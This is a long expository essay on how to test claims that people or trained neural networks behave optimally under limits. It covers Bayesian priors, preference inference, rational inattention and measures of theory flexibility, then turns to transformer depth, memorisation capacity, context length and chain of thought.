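By varying *a* and *b*, a modeller can match any answer between 0 and 1 in the last column. But each prior also fixes the reasoner's answer before the first toss. If a participant says 0.50 at the start and 0.20 after the four tosses, no Beta prior fits, including Beta(1, 15), because a reasoner who starts at 0.50 has to move towards the observed frequency of 0.75. If the participant says 0.50 and then 0.60, only Beta(3, 3) fits. These two answers fix both parameters, so the modeller must predict 0.64 after six heads in eight tosses.

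A modeller can still explain the participant's answers of 0.50 and then 0.20 as Bayesian by using a prior outside the Beta family. Suppose the participant initially thought there was a 37.5 per cent chance that the coin was two-headed and a 62.5 per cent chance that it landed heads one time in five. The average probability of heads is then 0.50. The single tail in the four tosses rules out the two-headed coin, which leaves 0.20. This prior looks contrived, but Bayes' rule doesn't exclude it.

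No prior can produce certain pairs of answers. If the coin's chance of heads is fixed and the tosses are independent, seeing a head can never make the next head less likely, so nobody can coherently give heads a probability of 0.50 before the first toss and 0.40 after a head. (Whatever its prior, a Bayesian predictor's predictions must also be consistent when averaged over the possible next tosses.) To explain the drop from 0.50 to 0.40 as optimal, the modeller would have to suppose that the participant expects heads and tails to alternate, which changes the problem the participant is solving.

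### Rules that no prior can justify

The complete class theorem, which the mathematician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s, shows how much a free prior allows in general. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. The theorem implies that every admissible rule is optimal for some prior, provided the number of states is finite and rules may be chosen at random. With infinitely many states, the theorem needs further conditions, and some admissible rules are only limits of rules that are optimal for some prior.

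For example, suppose a coin lands heads either 25 per cent or 75 per cent of the time, and a player sees one toss and guesses which bias the coin has. If we exclude random guessing, the player has four possible rules.

| Rule | Errors with the 25% coin | Errors with the 75% coin | Best if the prior probability of the 25% coin is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess 25% | 0% | 100% | above 0.75 |
| Always guess 75% | 100% | 0% | below 0.25 |
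| Guess 75% after heads, 25% after tails | 25% | 25% | between 0.25 and 0.75 |
| Guess 25% after heads, 75% after tails | 75% | 75% | never |

So the claim that a player is optimal for some prior rules out one rule in four. This is a weak claim, meaning little more than that no other rule beats the player's whichever coin it is. It also depends on a fixed measure of success. If the modeller may also suppose that the player enjoys being wrong, the excluded rule becomes the best one whenever the two coins are about equally likely.

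### When the goal is unknown as well

Computer scientists face this problem when they try to infer what people want from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and limits. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof is trivial, since a planner may produce the same behaviour whatever the reward.

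Someone who carries an umbrella on dry days and leaves it at home on wet ones may want to stay dry but misread forecasts. They may equally want to get wet and be good at it, or want nothing at all and follow a fixed routine. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more observation can't show which explanation is right.

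Scientists usually break such ties by preferring the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour. Three absurd explanations add almost nothing to that minimum: the person wants nothing and acts by rote, the person wants whatever they do, or the person wants the opposite and always picks the worst action. Simplicity also can't distinguish a sensible explanation from one that reverses the sign of both the reward and the planner's use of it.

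An explanation that people would accept probably needs a longer program, because it has to account for the size of each bias, including why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it, and all their simplicity results assume a reasonable programming language. They conclude that an observer needs some assumptions about goals or rationality that observation can't supply.

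They consider resource rationality as a source of such assumptions. In theory, a modeller could treat many biases as the best use of limited computation in some ancestral environment. They think this would be extremely difficult in practice. They also say it assumes that human goals are roughly evolution's goals, which they are sure is false.

The theorem depends on placing no restrictions on the planner. If an experimenter pays participants and assumes that they want the money, their goal is no longer one of the two unknowns.

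### An unknown cost that still forbids something

Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, keep the goal fixed and leave the limit unknown. They suppose that gathering information has a cost and that people stop when more would not be worth it. Although they assume almost nothing about the size or form of the cost, they derive a test that separates the patterns of mistakes that some cost could explain from those that no cost could.

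Suppose a screen is equally likely to show mostly red or mostly blue dots, and participants bet on which colour dominates. A correct bet wins $1 in one task and $10 in the other. The dots are equally hard to tell apart in both tasks, and each participant is as accurate when red dominates as when blue does. Here are three invented participants.

| Participant | Correct for $1 | Correct for $10 | Could any information cost explain this? |
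|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 80% | Yes |
| Ben | 80% | 60% | No |
| Cleo | 60% | 40% | No |

Cleo violates the condition *no improving action switches*, which requires people to make the best use of whatever information they gathered. In the $10 task, Cleo would be right 60 per cent of the time if they always made the opposite bet to the one they were inclined to make. Switching requires no extra information, so no cost of information can explain why Cleo doesn't do it.

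Ben violates *no improving attention cycles*, the condition that nobody can gain by exchanging the attention they give to different tasks. On average, Ben wins 0.8 × $1 + 0.6 × $10 = $6.80 from one bet of each kind. If Ben had swapped the attention given to the $1 and $10 screens, the average would have been 0.6 × $1 + 0.8 × $10 = $8.60. However much effort a careful look takes, the swap would leave the total effort unchanged, because Ben would still look carefully at one screen and carelessly at the other. Ben therefore gives up $1.80 without saving any effort. The condition also covers exchanges that pass attention around a cycle of three or more tasks.

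Ana meets both conditions, and Ana's choices also limit the possible cost. The step from 60 to 80 per cent accuracy is worth $0.20 in the $1 task, where Ana did not take it, and $2 in the $10 task, where Ana did. If Ana is optimal, the step costs between $0.20 and $2. A researcher could then offer Ana a $15 prize and predict accuracy of at least 80 per cent.

This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann. In Caplin and Dean's test, the experimenter knows the prizes and how likely each state is, and acquiring the same piece of information takes the same effort in every task. A modeller could still call Ben optimal by supposing that large prizes make people nervous, so concentrating takes more effort when $10 is at stake. That may be true. But if the effort can differ freely from task to task, the attention condition no longer rules anything out, and the modeller needs separate evidence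 about nerves.

### Measuring flexibility

Caplin and Dean show which behaviours an account forbids, but we also need to know what share of conceivable behaviour those make up. In *How Persuasive Is a Good Fit?* (2000), the psychologists Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler argued that when a theory with free parameters fits data closely, the fit on its own is weak evidence for the theory. The reader also needs to know which results the theory could not have fitted, whether the data are precise enough to exclude those results, and whether any of them was likely to happen. If a theory of forgetting excludes only the possibility that memory improves for ever, the fact that it fits ordinary forgetting curves does not support it.

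The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a simple way to charge a theory for its flexibility. Selten (1989), in *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*, considers theories that pick out a set of permitted outcomes, and scores them by

$$m = r - a$$

where *r* is the hit rate, the share of observations that fall in the permitted set, and *a* is the area, the size of that set as a share of all possible outcomes. A theory that permits everything has a hit rate of 1 and an area of 1, so it scores 0.

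In the coloured-dots example, each participant's result is a pair of accuracies, one for $1 and one for $10, so the possible results form a square. Optimal attention with an unknown cost requires both accuracies to be at least 50 per cent, which leaves a quarter of the square. It also requires the accuracy for $10 to be at least as high as the accuracy for $1, which leaves half of that quarter. The hit rates below are invented. The last account adds a known cost and predicts each accuracy to within five percentage points.

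| Account | Area | Hit rate | Selten's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything can happen | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| No worse than guessing | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Optimal attention, unknown cost | 0.125 | 0.80 | 0.675 |
| Optimal attention, known cost | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

Optimal attention with an unknown cost scores only slightly higher than the much less interesting claim that people do at least as well as guessing, so most of its success comes from participants doing better than chance. Selten also examined the ratio *r*/*a*, which here would put the known-cost account far ahead, at 30 against 6.4, although that account is wrong about 70 per cent of the participants. Selten showed that a set of plausible requirements on such a measure leads to the difference *r* − *a*.

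The index does not work for theories that consist of an equation with adjustable parameters, as Einsiedler (2026) explains in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*. If we ask a coin-watcher for three predictions, the possible answers fill a cube, but Beta priors have only two parameters, so the answers they permit form a surface inside it. Because a surface has no volume, Selten's area is zero for every such theory, however close its surface comes to every point in the cube.

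Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, avoid this by asking how nearly a model can fit, instead of whether it fits exactly. They generate random data, fit the model to each random data set as well as they can, and compare its error with that of a simple baseline:

$$\text{restrictiveness} = \frac{\text{average error of the fitted model on random data}}{\text{average error of the baseline on random data}}$$

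The restrictiveness score is 0 for a model that can fit anything, and 1 for a model that fits random data no better than the baseline does. In one illustration, the data are two numbers between 0 and 1. One model permits every pair in which the second number is larger, and another permits alternate cells of a grid, like the black squares of a chessboard. Each permits half of all pairs, so Selten's area is the same for both. The restrictiveness scores are about 0.30 for the first model and 0.02 for the second, because every point on the grid is close to a permitted cell.

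For the coloured dots, let the error be the squared distance from a participant's pair of accuracies to the nearest permitted pair, and let the baseline be someone who always guesses. Averaged over the whole square, the error is 5/48 for optimal attention with an unknown cost and 8/48 for the baseline, so restrictiveness is 0.625. But most of that comes from excluding worse-than-chance performance, which hardly anyone expected. If we draw the random data only from accuracies of 50 per cent or more, restrictiveness falls to about 0.06. How much this optimality claim rules out therefore depends heavily on what we thought possible beforehand, which was Roberts and Pashler's last point.

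Fudenberg and colleagues make the same choice explicitly. They state background constraints that any sensible data should meet, and measure what a model excludes beyond them. They test a version of cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people value gambles, with three parameters for each person's attitude to money and to probabilities. Its *completeness*, the share it achieved of the possible improvement over a baseline, was 95 per cent in predicting the guaranteed sums that people considered as good as various two-prize gambles.

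This success may owe more to flexibility than one would expect from a model with only three parameters. In a 2020 version of their paper, Fudenberg and colleagues reported a restrictiveness of just 0.29, even though the random data already respected the rule that a better gamble is worth more. When they removed the parameter that lets the value of money curve, completeness fell only to 91 per cent and restrictiveness rose to 0.49. Counting parameters would not have shown how much flexibility that one added.

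Both scores concern a model fitted to the data. Einsiedler asks how well a theory predicts when researchers take its parameters from earlier studies instead of fitting them to the new data. On the same kind of gambles, prospect theory kept 66 per cent of its fitted completeness, expected utility theory (the standard account of rational choice under risk) kept 85 per cent, and a theory in which people give extra weight to disappointing outcomes kept 3 per cent. The equations alone ruled out little conceivable behaviour, but adding the parameter values from the literature ruled out most of the rest.

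An optimality claim is harder to refute when its prior or limits are left free. For example, "this person is Bayesian with some Beta prior" and "this person is Bayesian with a Beta(3, 3) prior" use the same equation, but the second is much easier to refute, provided the prior does not come from the answers it is supposed to explain.

### If every shortcoming counts as a limit

One response is to stop trying to test optimality. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis*, counts as a constraint any psychological factor that impairs performance at a task in a particular environment. By definition, everyone is then doing the best they can given their constraints. Fleig-Goldstein calls the assumption of optimality "secure (indeed, unfalsifiable)" and considers this an advantage, because only the claims about constraints can then be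 falsified.

The paper's example is a ladder of four hypotheses about how people draw inferences:

1. They cannot perceive everything relevant, so they must infer the rest, and they do this perfectly by Bayes' rule.
2. They also have finite memory, so they can only approximate Bayes' rule.
3. They also pay an energy cost for each sample, or possibility they consider, so they consider fewer than their memory could hold.
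4. They also consider fewer than they have the energy for.

Each hypothesis keeps the earlier constraints and adds one. Fleig-Goldstein argues that researchers should start with the least constrained hypothesis, because fewer constraints make a hypothesis easier to refute. If people have finite memory, a hard enough task will eventually expose it and refute perfect inference. But if people are perfect reasoners, no run of successes will refute finite memory, since the next task might be the one that exceeds it. Curve fitting has the same asymmetry. Precise enough measurements will eventually rule out a quadratic law if the true law is cubic, but no measurements can rule out a law with a tiny cubic term if the true law is quadratic.

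Fleig-Goldstein uses results by the philosophers Kevin Kelly and Konstantin Genin to derive a rule from this: researchers should add a constraint only when the data require it. Researchers who follow this rule will eventually reach the right set of constraints and never abandon it afterwards. Those who assume finite memory too early may never give up the assumption, even if it is false. If they are willing to give it up, a long run of good performance can make them drop it when it is true, and they will have to return to it later.

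This is a good argument for a research strategy, within limits that Fleig-Goldstein mostly acknowledges. It applies only when one hypothesis includes all the constraints of another, so it gives no reason to prefer the hypothesis that memory is scarce to the hypothesis that energy is scarce. The strategy is also guaranteed to succeed only in the long run, with no bound on how many experiments that takes.

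On the fourth rung, someone has the energy to consider more possibilities but doesn't, so in ordinary terms they aren't making the best use of what they have. Fleig-Goldstein counts this misallocation as one more constraint and calls the person optimal relative to it. To keep this from becoming empty, the paper identifies a constraint with the conditions under which performance breaks down, such as lists of more than a certain length, and not with the breakdown itself. Statements about constraints are then testable, but everyone is now optimal by definition. Davis and Marcus objected to this result, which Fleig-Goldstein takes as a premise.

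In *Closing the Loop*, Fleig-Goldstein gives an example of inferring a limit this way. Anderson's ideal solution to sorting objects into groups requires tracking every possible grouping, and there are far too many for a person to track. Sanborn and colleagues studied approximations called particle filters, which keep a limited number of candidate groupings, or particles, chosen at random in proportion to their probability. A filter with a hundred particles came close to the ideal solution, but people behaved most like a filter with one particle.

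The philosopher Thomas Icard then ran simulations and found that ten particles did better than fewer, but a second particle added only about 1 or 2 per cent of the difference in payoff between a right and a wrong prediction. If people are optimal, the resources a second particle uses must be worth more to them than that gain. Like any limit inferred this way, this value needs to be tested on other tasks, which Fleig-Goldstein leaves to future research.

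### Taking the limits as given

Researchers studying people assume optimality and infer the limits. An engineer decides many of a neural network's limits before training, so researchers can start from those limits and test whether the network is optimal.

Suppose an engineer builds a machine whose input holds only the most recent toss of a coin, and trains it to predict the next toss. The coins it trains on have a chance of heads that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best probability of heads the machine can give is 0.67 after a head and 0.33 after a tail. So the engineer can work out, before switching the machine on, that its best prediction after heads, heads, heads, tails is 0.33, while a reasoner who remembered all four tosses would say 0.67.

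If a person says 0.33 after those four tosses, a psychologist who assumes optimality can infer that they remember only the last one. If they say 0.45, the psychologist can try a slightly better memory or a different prior. But if a machine answers 0.45, it is not optimal for the stated goal, environment and limit. The engineer built its memory, so they cannot attribute the answer to a different one. Stopping training too early may explain why the machine is not optimal, but the claim that it is optimal would still be false.

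If the machine's memory and prior are left free, any answer between 0 and 1 counts as optimal. Fixing both leaves 0.33 as the only optimal answer. The prediction's area, Selten's term for the share of possible outcomes a theory allows, therefore shrinks from the whole range to a single point plus the measurement error we allow. A real network has many more limits than this machine, and the calculation helps only if the specified limits are the ones that actually constrain the network.

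### What a network can tell us about people

If a trained network passes such a test, the result shows that one kind of learning can bring one kind of system close to the best it can do. It doesn't directly show anything about people, who have different brains and weren't trained on a written objective. To extend the result to them, we would need a reason to think that evolution and experience work on brains in a similar way.

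Networks may be more useful for checking the methods that psychologists apply to people. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the methods of neuroscience in a similar way in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They analysed a simulated processor from early home computers, with about 3,500 transistors, as if it were a brain while it ran three video games. Engineers know exactly how this chip works, so Jonas and Kording could compare their results with the truth. When they disabled transistors one at a time, they found some that stopped only *Donkey Kong* from running. Each of these transistors does a small, general job that only this game happened to depend on, though a neuroscientist might mistake them for transistors specific to *Donkey Kong*. The analyses found real structure in the data but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

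A processor is an imperfect stand-in for a brain, because engineers designed it part by part and it never learned anything. A trained network is closer in that respect. A researcher could ask a colleague who doesn't know a network's limits to infer them from its behaviour, assuming optimality, and then check the answer against the specification. If the answer was wrong even though the network was near its optimum, we should trust the same inference less when psychologists apply it to people. A correct answer would be weaker evidence in favour of applying it to people, because the method assumes that people are near their optimum and they may be far from it.

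Even the one-toss machine's predictions would be ambiguous in such a trial. A reasoner with perfect memory who believes that each toss repeats the previous one two times in three would also predict 0.67 after every head and 0.33 after every tail, so no sequence of tosses could distinguish the unusual belief from the short memory. The engineer can tell which explanation is right by checking how many tosses the input holds. A psychologist testing a person could provide a written record of all the tosses. If the person's answer after three heads and a tail then rises from 0.33 to 0.67, memory was the limit, whereas someone who believes that tosses tend to repeat would still answer 0.33.

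## What is known exactly about a trained network, and what is not

The one-toss machine has a single limit, whereas a transformer's specification gives at least six: depth, width, number of attention heads, number of weights, numerical precision and context length. All six are exact numbers, but what they prevent the network from doing is often much less clear.

### What each limit rules out

Depth bounds how many operations a network can carry out one after another while it produces a token, because each layer can use only the results of the layers below it. Layers are a rough unit, since each contains many smaller operations. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures depth more finely by redrawing the network as a circuit whose parts each perform one simple operation on at most two numbers. Adding four numbers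 takes two steps in such a circuit, because it can add two pairs at once and then add the results. A network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output needs at most nine steps. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the limit ranges from 4,490 steps for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest, at the longest input each accepts.

These figures are upper bounds, since a different circuit might give the same outputs in fewer steps. They also don't translate directly into steps of reasoning. Suppose a text says who reports to whom in a company, and the network has to name the person eight levels above Ann. Going up one level at a time would take eight lookups in a row. But if the network runs lookups for every employee in parallel, it can find the person two levels above each of them in the first round, four levels above in the second, and eight in the third. *A Little Depth Goes a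 Long Way* (2025) shows that transformers whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input's length can decide whether a path connects two points in a directed graph. A modeller therefore has to find the best program for a given depth to work out what that depth allows.

Proving that a task is impossible at a given depth is harder. *Let Me Think!* (2025) uses the result that a class of simple circuits called TC⁰ can closely approximate any transformer of fixed depth. Most complexity theorists believe that these circuits cannot decide whether two points in a large graph are connected, but nobody has proved it. The result also concerns inputs that grow without limit, so it does not give the exact input length at which a 48-layer network must fail.

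Width limits how much information one position can carry from one layer to the next. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each holds at most 65,536 bits, though it can represent more than 4,096 features if they overlap, which researchers call superposition. A network that processes a thousand tokens has a thousand such vectors at every layer, and its attention heads can draw on all of them.

Each head takes one weighted average, so the number of heads limits how many separate lookups a layer can make from each position. Many recent models have separate counts for query heads and key-value heads. Raschka's *nemotron 3 ultra latent moe* reports that each attention layer of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra has 64 query heads and two key-value heads. The layer can run 64 different searches at once, but each group of 32 query heads searches the same description of the text and draws on the same content.

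Multiplying the parameter count by the bits per parameter gives the total number of bits that describe the network, as *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) points out. Training cannot store more than that. But many large models are now mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, so their active parameter count is much smaller than their total.

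Precision limits how many values each number can take, and some theoretical results depend on it. One proof from 2021 shows that transformers can carry out any computation if their numbers have unlimited precision. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) notes that the proof does not apply to real networks with 16-bit numbers. It also cites lower bounds on what a transformer needs for some tasks, and these bounds rest on no unproven assumption. In them, the number of heads, the width and the precision together determine how much information can move between positions. But one network may use several number formats. NVIDIA (2026) trained Nemotron with most matrix multiplications in a 4-bit format and made exceptions for selected layers.

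Context length is the firmest of the six limits, because text outside the window cannot affect the output. But the user's text rarely gets the whole window. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) explains that the provider's instructions and the earlier conversation take up part of it. Only 12 of Nemotron's layers use attention, which gives them direct access to earlier tokens in the window. Its many Mamba layers keep a running state that they update with each token, rather than a separate record of each one.

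Counting the tokens in a transformer's context window requires no theory of the model's behaviour. People sometimes compare the window to working memory, the store that holds a phone number while someone dials it, but psychologists have no specification for working memory and must estimate its size from behaviour. They might read out longer and longer lists of digits until a person makes mistakes. Someone who correctly repeats 1, 9, 4, 5, 2, 0, 2, 6 may be holding eight digits or two years, so the estimate depends on a theory of how people group items.

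### Goal, data and training

An optimality account also needs the objective, the training distribution and some knowledge of how training went. A modeller who knows every detail of the architecture but not the training distribution can still call the answer of 4.4 in the regression example optimal by assuming a different variance.

Commercial language models rarely have a single objective, because companies usually train them first to predict text and then to give answers that people rate highly or that pass automatic checks. An answer that is optimal for one of these goals may be poor for another. A modeller also needs to know which optimiser (the rule that adjusts the weights during training) the engineers used and how long they ran it, even though the definition of bounded optimality does not mention the optimiser. Without this information, the modeller cannot judge whether the network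 is likely to be near its optimum.

A researcher who trains a small network chooses all of this. Outsiders can inspect an open-weight model but usually know little about its training, and even its parameter count can need interpretation. Amazon (2026) released the open-weight model Ergo on 1 December. EconoTimes' *Amazon Opens Amazon Ergo Weights, Reports Up to 2,200 Tokens per Second* (2026) gives it 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active for each token, and a context window of 1 million tokens. Amazon's page for Ergo on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, shows 598 billion parameters, probably because the files pack two 4-bit weights into each byte and the site counts bytes.

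Amazon says it excluded the data for its own held-out test tasks from Ergo's training. This helps readers trust the test scores, but to derive optimal behaviour, a modeller needs to know what the training data did contain. Some companies publish more. NVIDIA released several of Nemotron's training datasets, including 173 billion tokens of code. AMD's *Introducing Instella-MoE* offers the data mixtures, training code and intermediate checkpoints of a model with 27 layers and a width of 2,048. But even a complete copy of the training text would not be enough to work out the best possible predictions, because nobody can write down the process that generates human writing the way we can for coin tosses.

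Companies that keep their models closed often disclose little beyond the context length, and outsiders may be unable to use all of it. OpenAI lists a context length of 400,000 tokens for GPT-5.4-mini, but *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) reports that OpenAI's service consistently returned errors for inputs of 320,000 tokens. The paper could not determine whether the network or the software around it caused the errors.

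| | Small network trained by the experimenter | Open-weight model, such as Ergo | Closed commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, width, heads | Known exactly | Readable from the released files | Usually secret |
| Parameter count | Known exactly | Known, in total and per token | Usually secret |
| Precision | Known exactly | Known for the released weights, not always for training | Usually secret |
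| Context length | Known exactly | Known | Advertised |
| Objective | Known exactly | Known in outline | Known in outline |
| Training distribution | Known exactly, often as a formula | Usually unpublished | Secret |
| Optimiser and length of training | Known exactly, and repeatable | Sometimes published | Usually secret |

The first column is normally the only one where a researcher can derive the optimal behaviour without guessing any inputs. Experiments on small networks and artificial tasks are therefore the cleanest tests, though it is uncertain how far their results apply to large language models.

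### When the stated limit is not the one that matters

A network may not use the full amount of a resource listed in the first column. The *nominal resource* is the amount stated in the specification, such as 80 layers. The *usable resource* is the amount that the trained network can or does use. If the usable amount is much smaller, the nominal limit may explain little about the network's behaviour.

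In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) looked for such a gap in the use of depth, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They ran school maths problems through the network, then ran them again with one layer skipped, and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network often changed them a great deal, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less and had almost no effect on the processing of later tokens.

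They also used the logit lens, which converts the vector after each layer directly into a prediction, as if no layers remained. From about the middle of the network, these early predictions moved steadily towards the final one, so the second half seems mostly to refine a rough prediction made by the first half. The network did not rely more on its later layers for harder maths problems or for questions that require chaining more facts together.

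Llama's late layers mattered as much as its early ones for predicting the current token. Refining that prediction lowers the next-token loss, which falls from 1.39 to 1.20, for example, when the probability of the correct token rises from 0.25 to 0.30. So the second half of the network may be well used for predicting text, even though it adds little to the number of reasoning steps. When Csordás and colleagues trained smaller networks from scratch on maths questions, however, later steps of a calculation used later layers, so the architecture alone does not determine usable depth.

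*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) uses three measures of usable depth, which give very different results for the same 48-layer model, Qwen2.5-14B, on the same maths problems.

| Usable depth ends where | Layer |
|---|---|
| Layers switch from mostly erasing information to strengthening it | 30 |
| The gap between the early and final predictions falls below half its maximum | 40 |
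| The overlap between the five likeliest tokens and the final five exceeds 0.3 | 45 |

Hu and colleagues chose the thresholds of one half and 0.3 themselves, and they admit that their measures are somewhat unstable. For one small model, the second measure gives layer 20 on everyday sentences, layer 24 on competition maths and layer 1 on school maths.

Other studies, using different tasks and measures, have found evidence that networks do adapt how much of their depth they use. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short family stories and asked how two people were related, which required combining between two and ten relationships. In some of the larger models, the right answer began to emerge several layers earlier when there were few relationships to combine than when there were many. The evidence was clearer in models trained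 specifically on the task, and strongest when this training did not have to preserve general language ability. Training can therefore change a network's usable depth without changing its number of layers.

### How many bits a weight can hold

Researchers can measure storage more precisely. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small transformers on random sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities. Such data has no pattern to learn, so a network can do better than chance only by memorising it. Each token contains 11 bits of information, so a sequence contains 704 bits.

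The trained network's probabilities show how much of this it has stored. If it gives each correct token a probability of one half, someone with access to the network needs only one bit per token, or 64 bits, to reconstruct the sequence. The network has then memorised 704 − 64 = 640 bits. Morris and colleagues added up the memorised bits over the whole dataset and repeated the experiment with increasingly large datasets. The total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

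They then found that networks stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter when each parameter had 16 bits, and 3.83 when each had 32. Doubling the precision therefore increased usable storage by only about 9 per cent. The eight-megabyte transformer described earlier has a nominal capacity of 67 million bits, but at 3.51 bits per parameter it could memorise only about 15 million.

The other bits may still be needed, because the network must have weights precise enough to compute with. The measured figure is also a lower bound, because a better training procedure might store more. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) shows how much the procedure can matter. It applies the same kind of measurement to adapters, small sets of extra weights that engineers add to a finished model. For several models, the measured capacity was zero on the largest dataset. The adapters had learned something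 about random tokens in general, but 16,000 training steps were too few for them to memorise any sequence well enough to count. A test on that dataset alone would have wrongly suggested that the adapters could store nothing.

### How much of the window works

The gap between nominal and usable context is the best known. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents, with inputs of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. All but one were less accurate with the longer input, and the exception did so badly at both lengths that its slight improvement was probably noise. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell by 27.7 percentage points, although Meta advertises a 128,000-token window for it. In *LongBench Pro* (2026), a model with a claimed context of 4 million tokens scored 45 out of 100, lower than most models with a claimed context of only 128,000.

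Usable context, too, depends on how researchers measure it. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which three sizes of Qwen3 had to track a variable through six changes. The 8-billion-parameter version was making errors by 16,000 tokens, while the 14- and 32-billion versions were still correct at 28,000, the longest input in the test. Researchers must decide how many errors are acceptable before they can put a figure on the smallest model's usable context. Because the test used only a few lengths, it can show only that this figure lies between two of them.

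Part of the window can also go unused because the task doesn't require it. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports experiments in which leading models lost little or no accuracy on long tasks when software repeatedly condensed their history to keep the context short. Even if the models could use a million-token window well, its size would not have explained their behaviour on these tasks.

A larger nominal limit can make a network worse. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) compares models trained with windows of different lengths. Longer windows improved predictions up to a point, after which performance levelled off or declined. The decline must come from training, either because the longer window changed what the network was trained on or because it made good weights harder to find. A limit on resources can't explain it. A long-window network could ignore the extra text and do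 whatever the best short-window network does, so its lowest achievable loss on the same test cannot be higher.

### Why written-out reasoning adds steps

So far, depth has meant the number of layers a network applies to produce one token. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer (*chain of thought*), which allows far more steps in a row.

Within a single pass, information moves only upwards through the layers. Each layer can use the vectors of earlier positions, but only those that lower layers produced. No layer can therefore process a result that first appears in the top layer until the network writes a token that expresses it. That token enters at the bottom layer and passes through all the layers. A 40-layer network that answers with its first token applies 40 layers in a row. If it writes 200 tokens first, its answer can depend on a chain of 201 × 40 = 8,040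 layers.

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits from one pass to the next, compared with 65,536 for the vector in the earlier example. Still, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), transformers that write enough intermediate tokens can in theory solve problems believed to lie beyond TC⁰, and can carry out any computation if the number of tokens is unlimited. But *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* shows that a transformer remains within TC⁰ if the number of intermediate tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

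Experiments also show a large benefit from written steps. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* cites a 2021 result in which a model with six billion parameters solved 20.6 per cent of school maths problems after training with written steps, but 5.2 per cent after training to give the answer alone. Csordás and colleagues point out that written steps also give the network more to learn from during training, so the extra serial steps may not explain the whole difference. But reasoning models do not seem to use more of their layers for each token than the ordinary models they were built from. Hu and colleagues compared several such pairs, found no increase in usable depth, and attributed the better results to the longer text.

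For an optimality account, letting a network write more than one token can turn a hard limit into a trade-off. If an experimenter accepts only a one-token answer, the layer count is a hard limit on serial steps. If the network can write at any length, the number of steps also depends on when it stops. Ergo can write up to 128,000 tokens, far more than most questions require, so the length of its answers depends mainly on how training balanced length against accuracy. An outsider who doesn't know that balance could call either a short answer or a long one optimal, as with the quick and slow procedures earlier.

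### A known limit or a relevant one

Suppose a 48-layer network names the right person in the chain-of-command task up to five levels above Ann and guesses beyond that. The method of doubling the distance needs only a few layers, so 48 should be enough for much longer chains. This is a problem for a modeller who wants to say that the network does the best it can under its limits.

Under Russell and Subramanian's definition, a network is not bounded-optimal if some other setting of its weights would do better on the tasks it was trained for, whether or not it uses all its layers. If no other setting would do better, perhaps because long chains never came up in training, the network may be optimal, but its depth does not explain its errors, since a network with twice as many layers could be equally optimal and make the same ones.

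The modeller might reply that the network is optimal given its *usable* depth. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but if the only evidence for that depth is that errors begin after five levels, the modeller has fitted the depth to the errors it is supposed to explain. Measuring usable depth inside the network doesn't necessarily help, because a modeller who can choose between 30, 40 and 45 layers after seeing the errors still has a free parameter, even though each figure comes from a real measurement.

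The nominal limit is known but may have nothing to do with the behaviour. The usable limit is relevant, but it may depend on the behaviour it is meant to explain. Measuring the usable limit on one task and using it to predict behaviour on another avoids this circularity. Morris and colleagues did something close to this when they measured capacity on random sequences and then trained networks on ordinary web text. As the training set grows, the loss on new text can get worse before it improves, a pattern called double descent. The improvement began when the information in the training text exceeded the measured capacity. The researchers suggest that a network that can no longer memorise each text separately has to learn what the texts have in common.

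They also predicted how easily someone could tell from a network's loss whether a text had been in its training data. This should become harder as the dataset grows relative to the network's capacity. They fitted three constants in a formula to results from small networks, then used the formula to choose dataset sizes for two larger ones. The results below are on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

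| Predicted score | Observed, 124 million parameters | Observed, 1.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 53.4 | 54.6 |
| 75 | 65.7 | 71.1 |
| 95 | 98.0 | 95.9 |

Morris and colleagues are too generous in describing their predictions as generally within 1.5 points, since one is off by more than nine. The predictions also depend on the three constants, so they are not zero-parameter predictions. But the constants were set without data from the larger networks, so the formula could have failed badly on those networks, and it mostly didn't.

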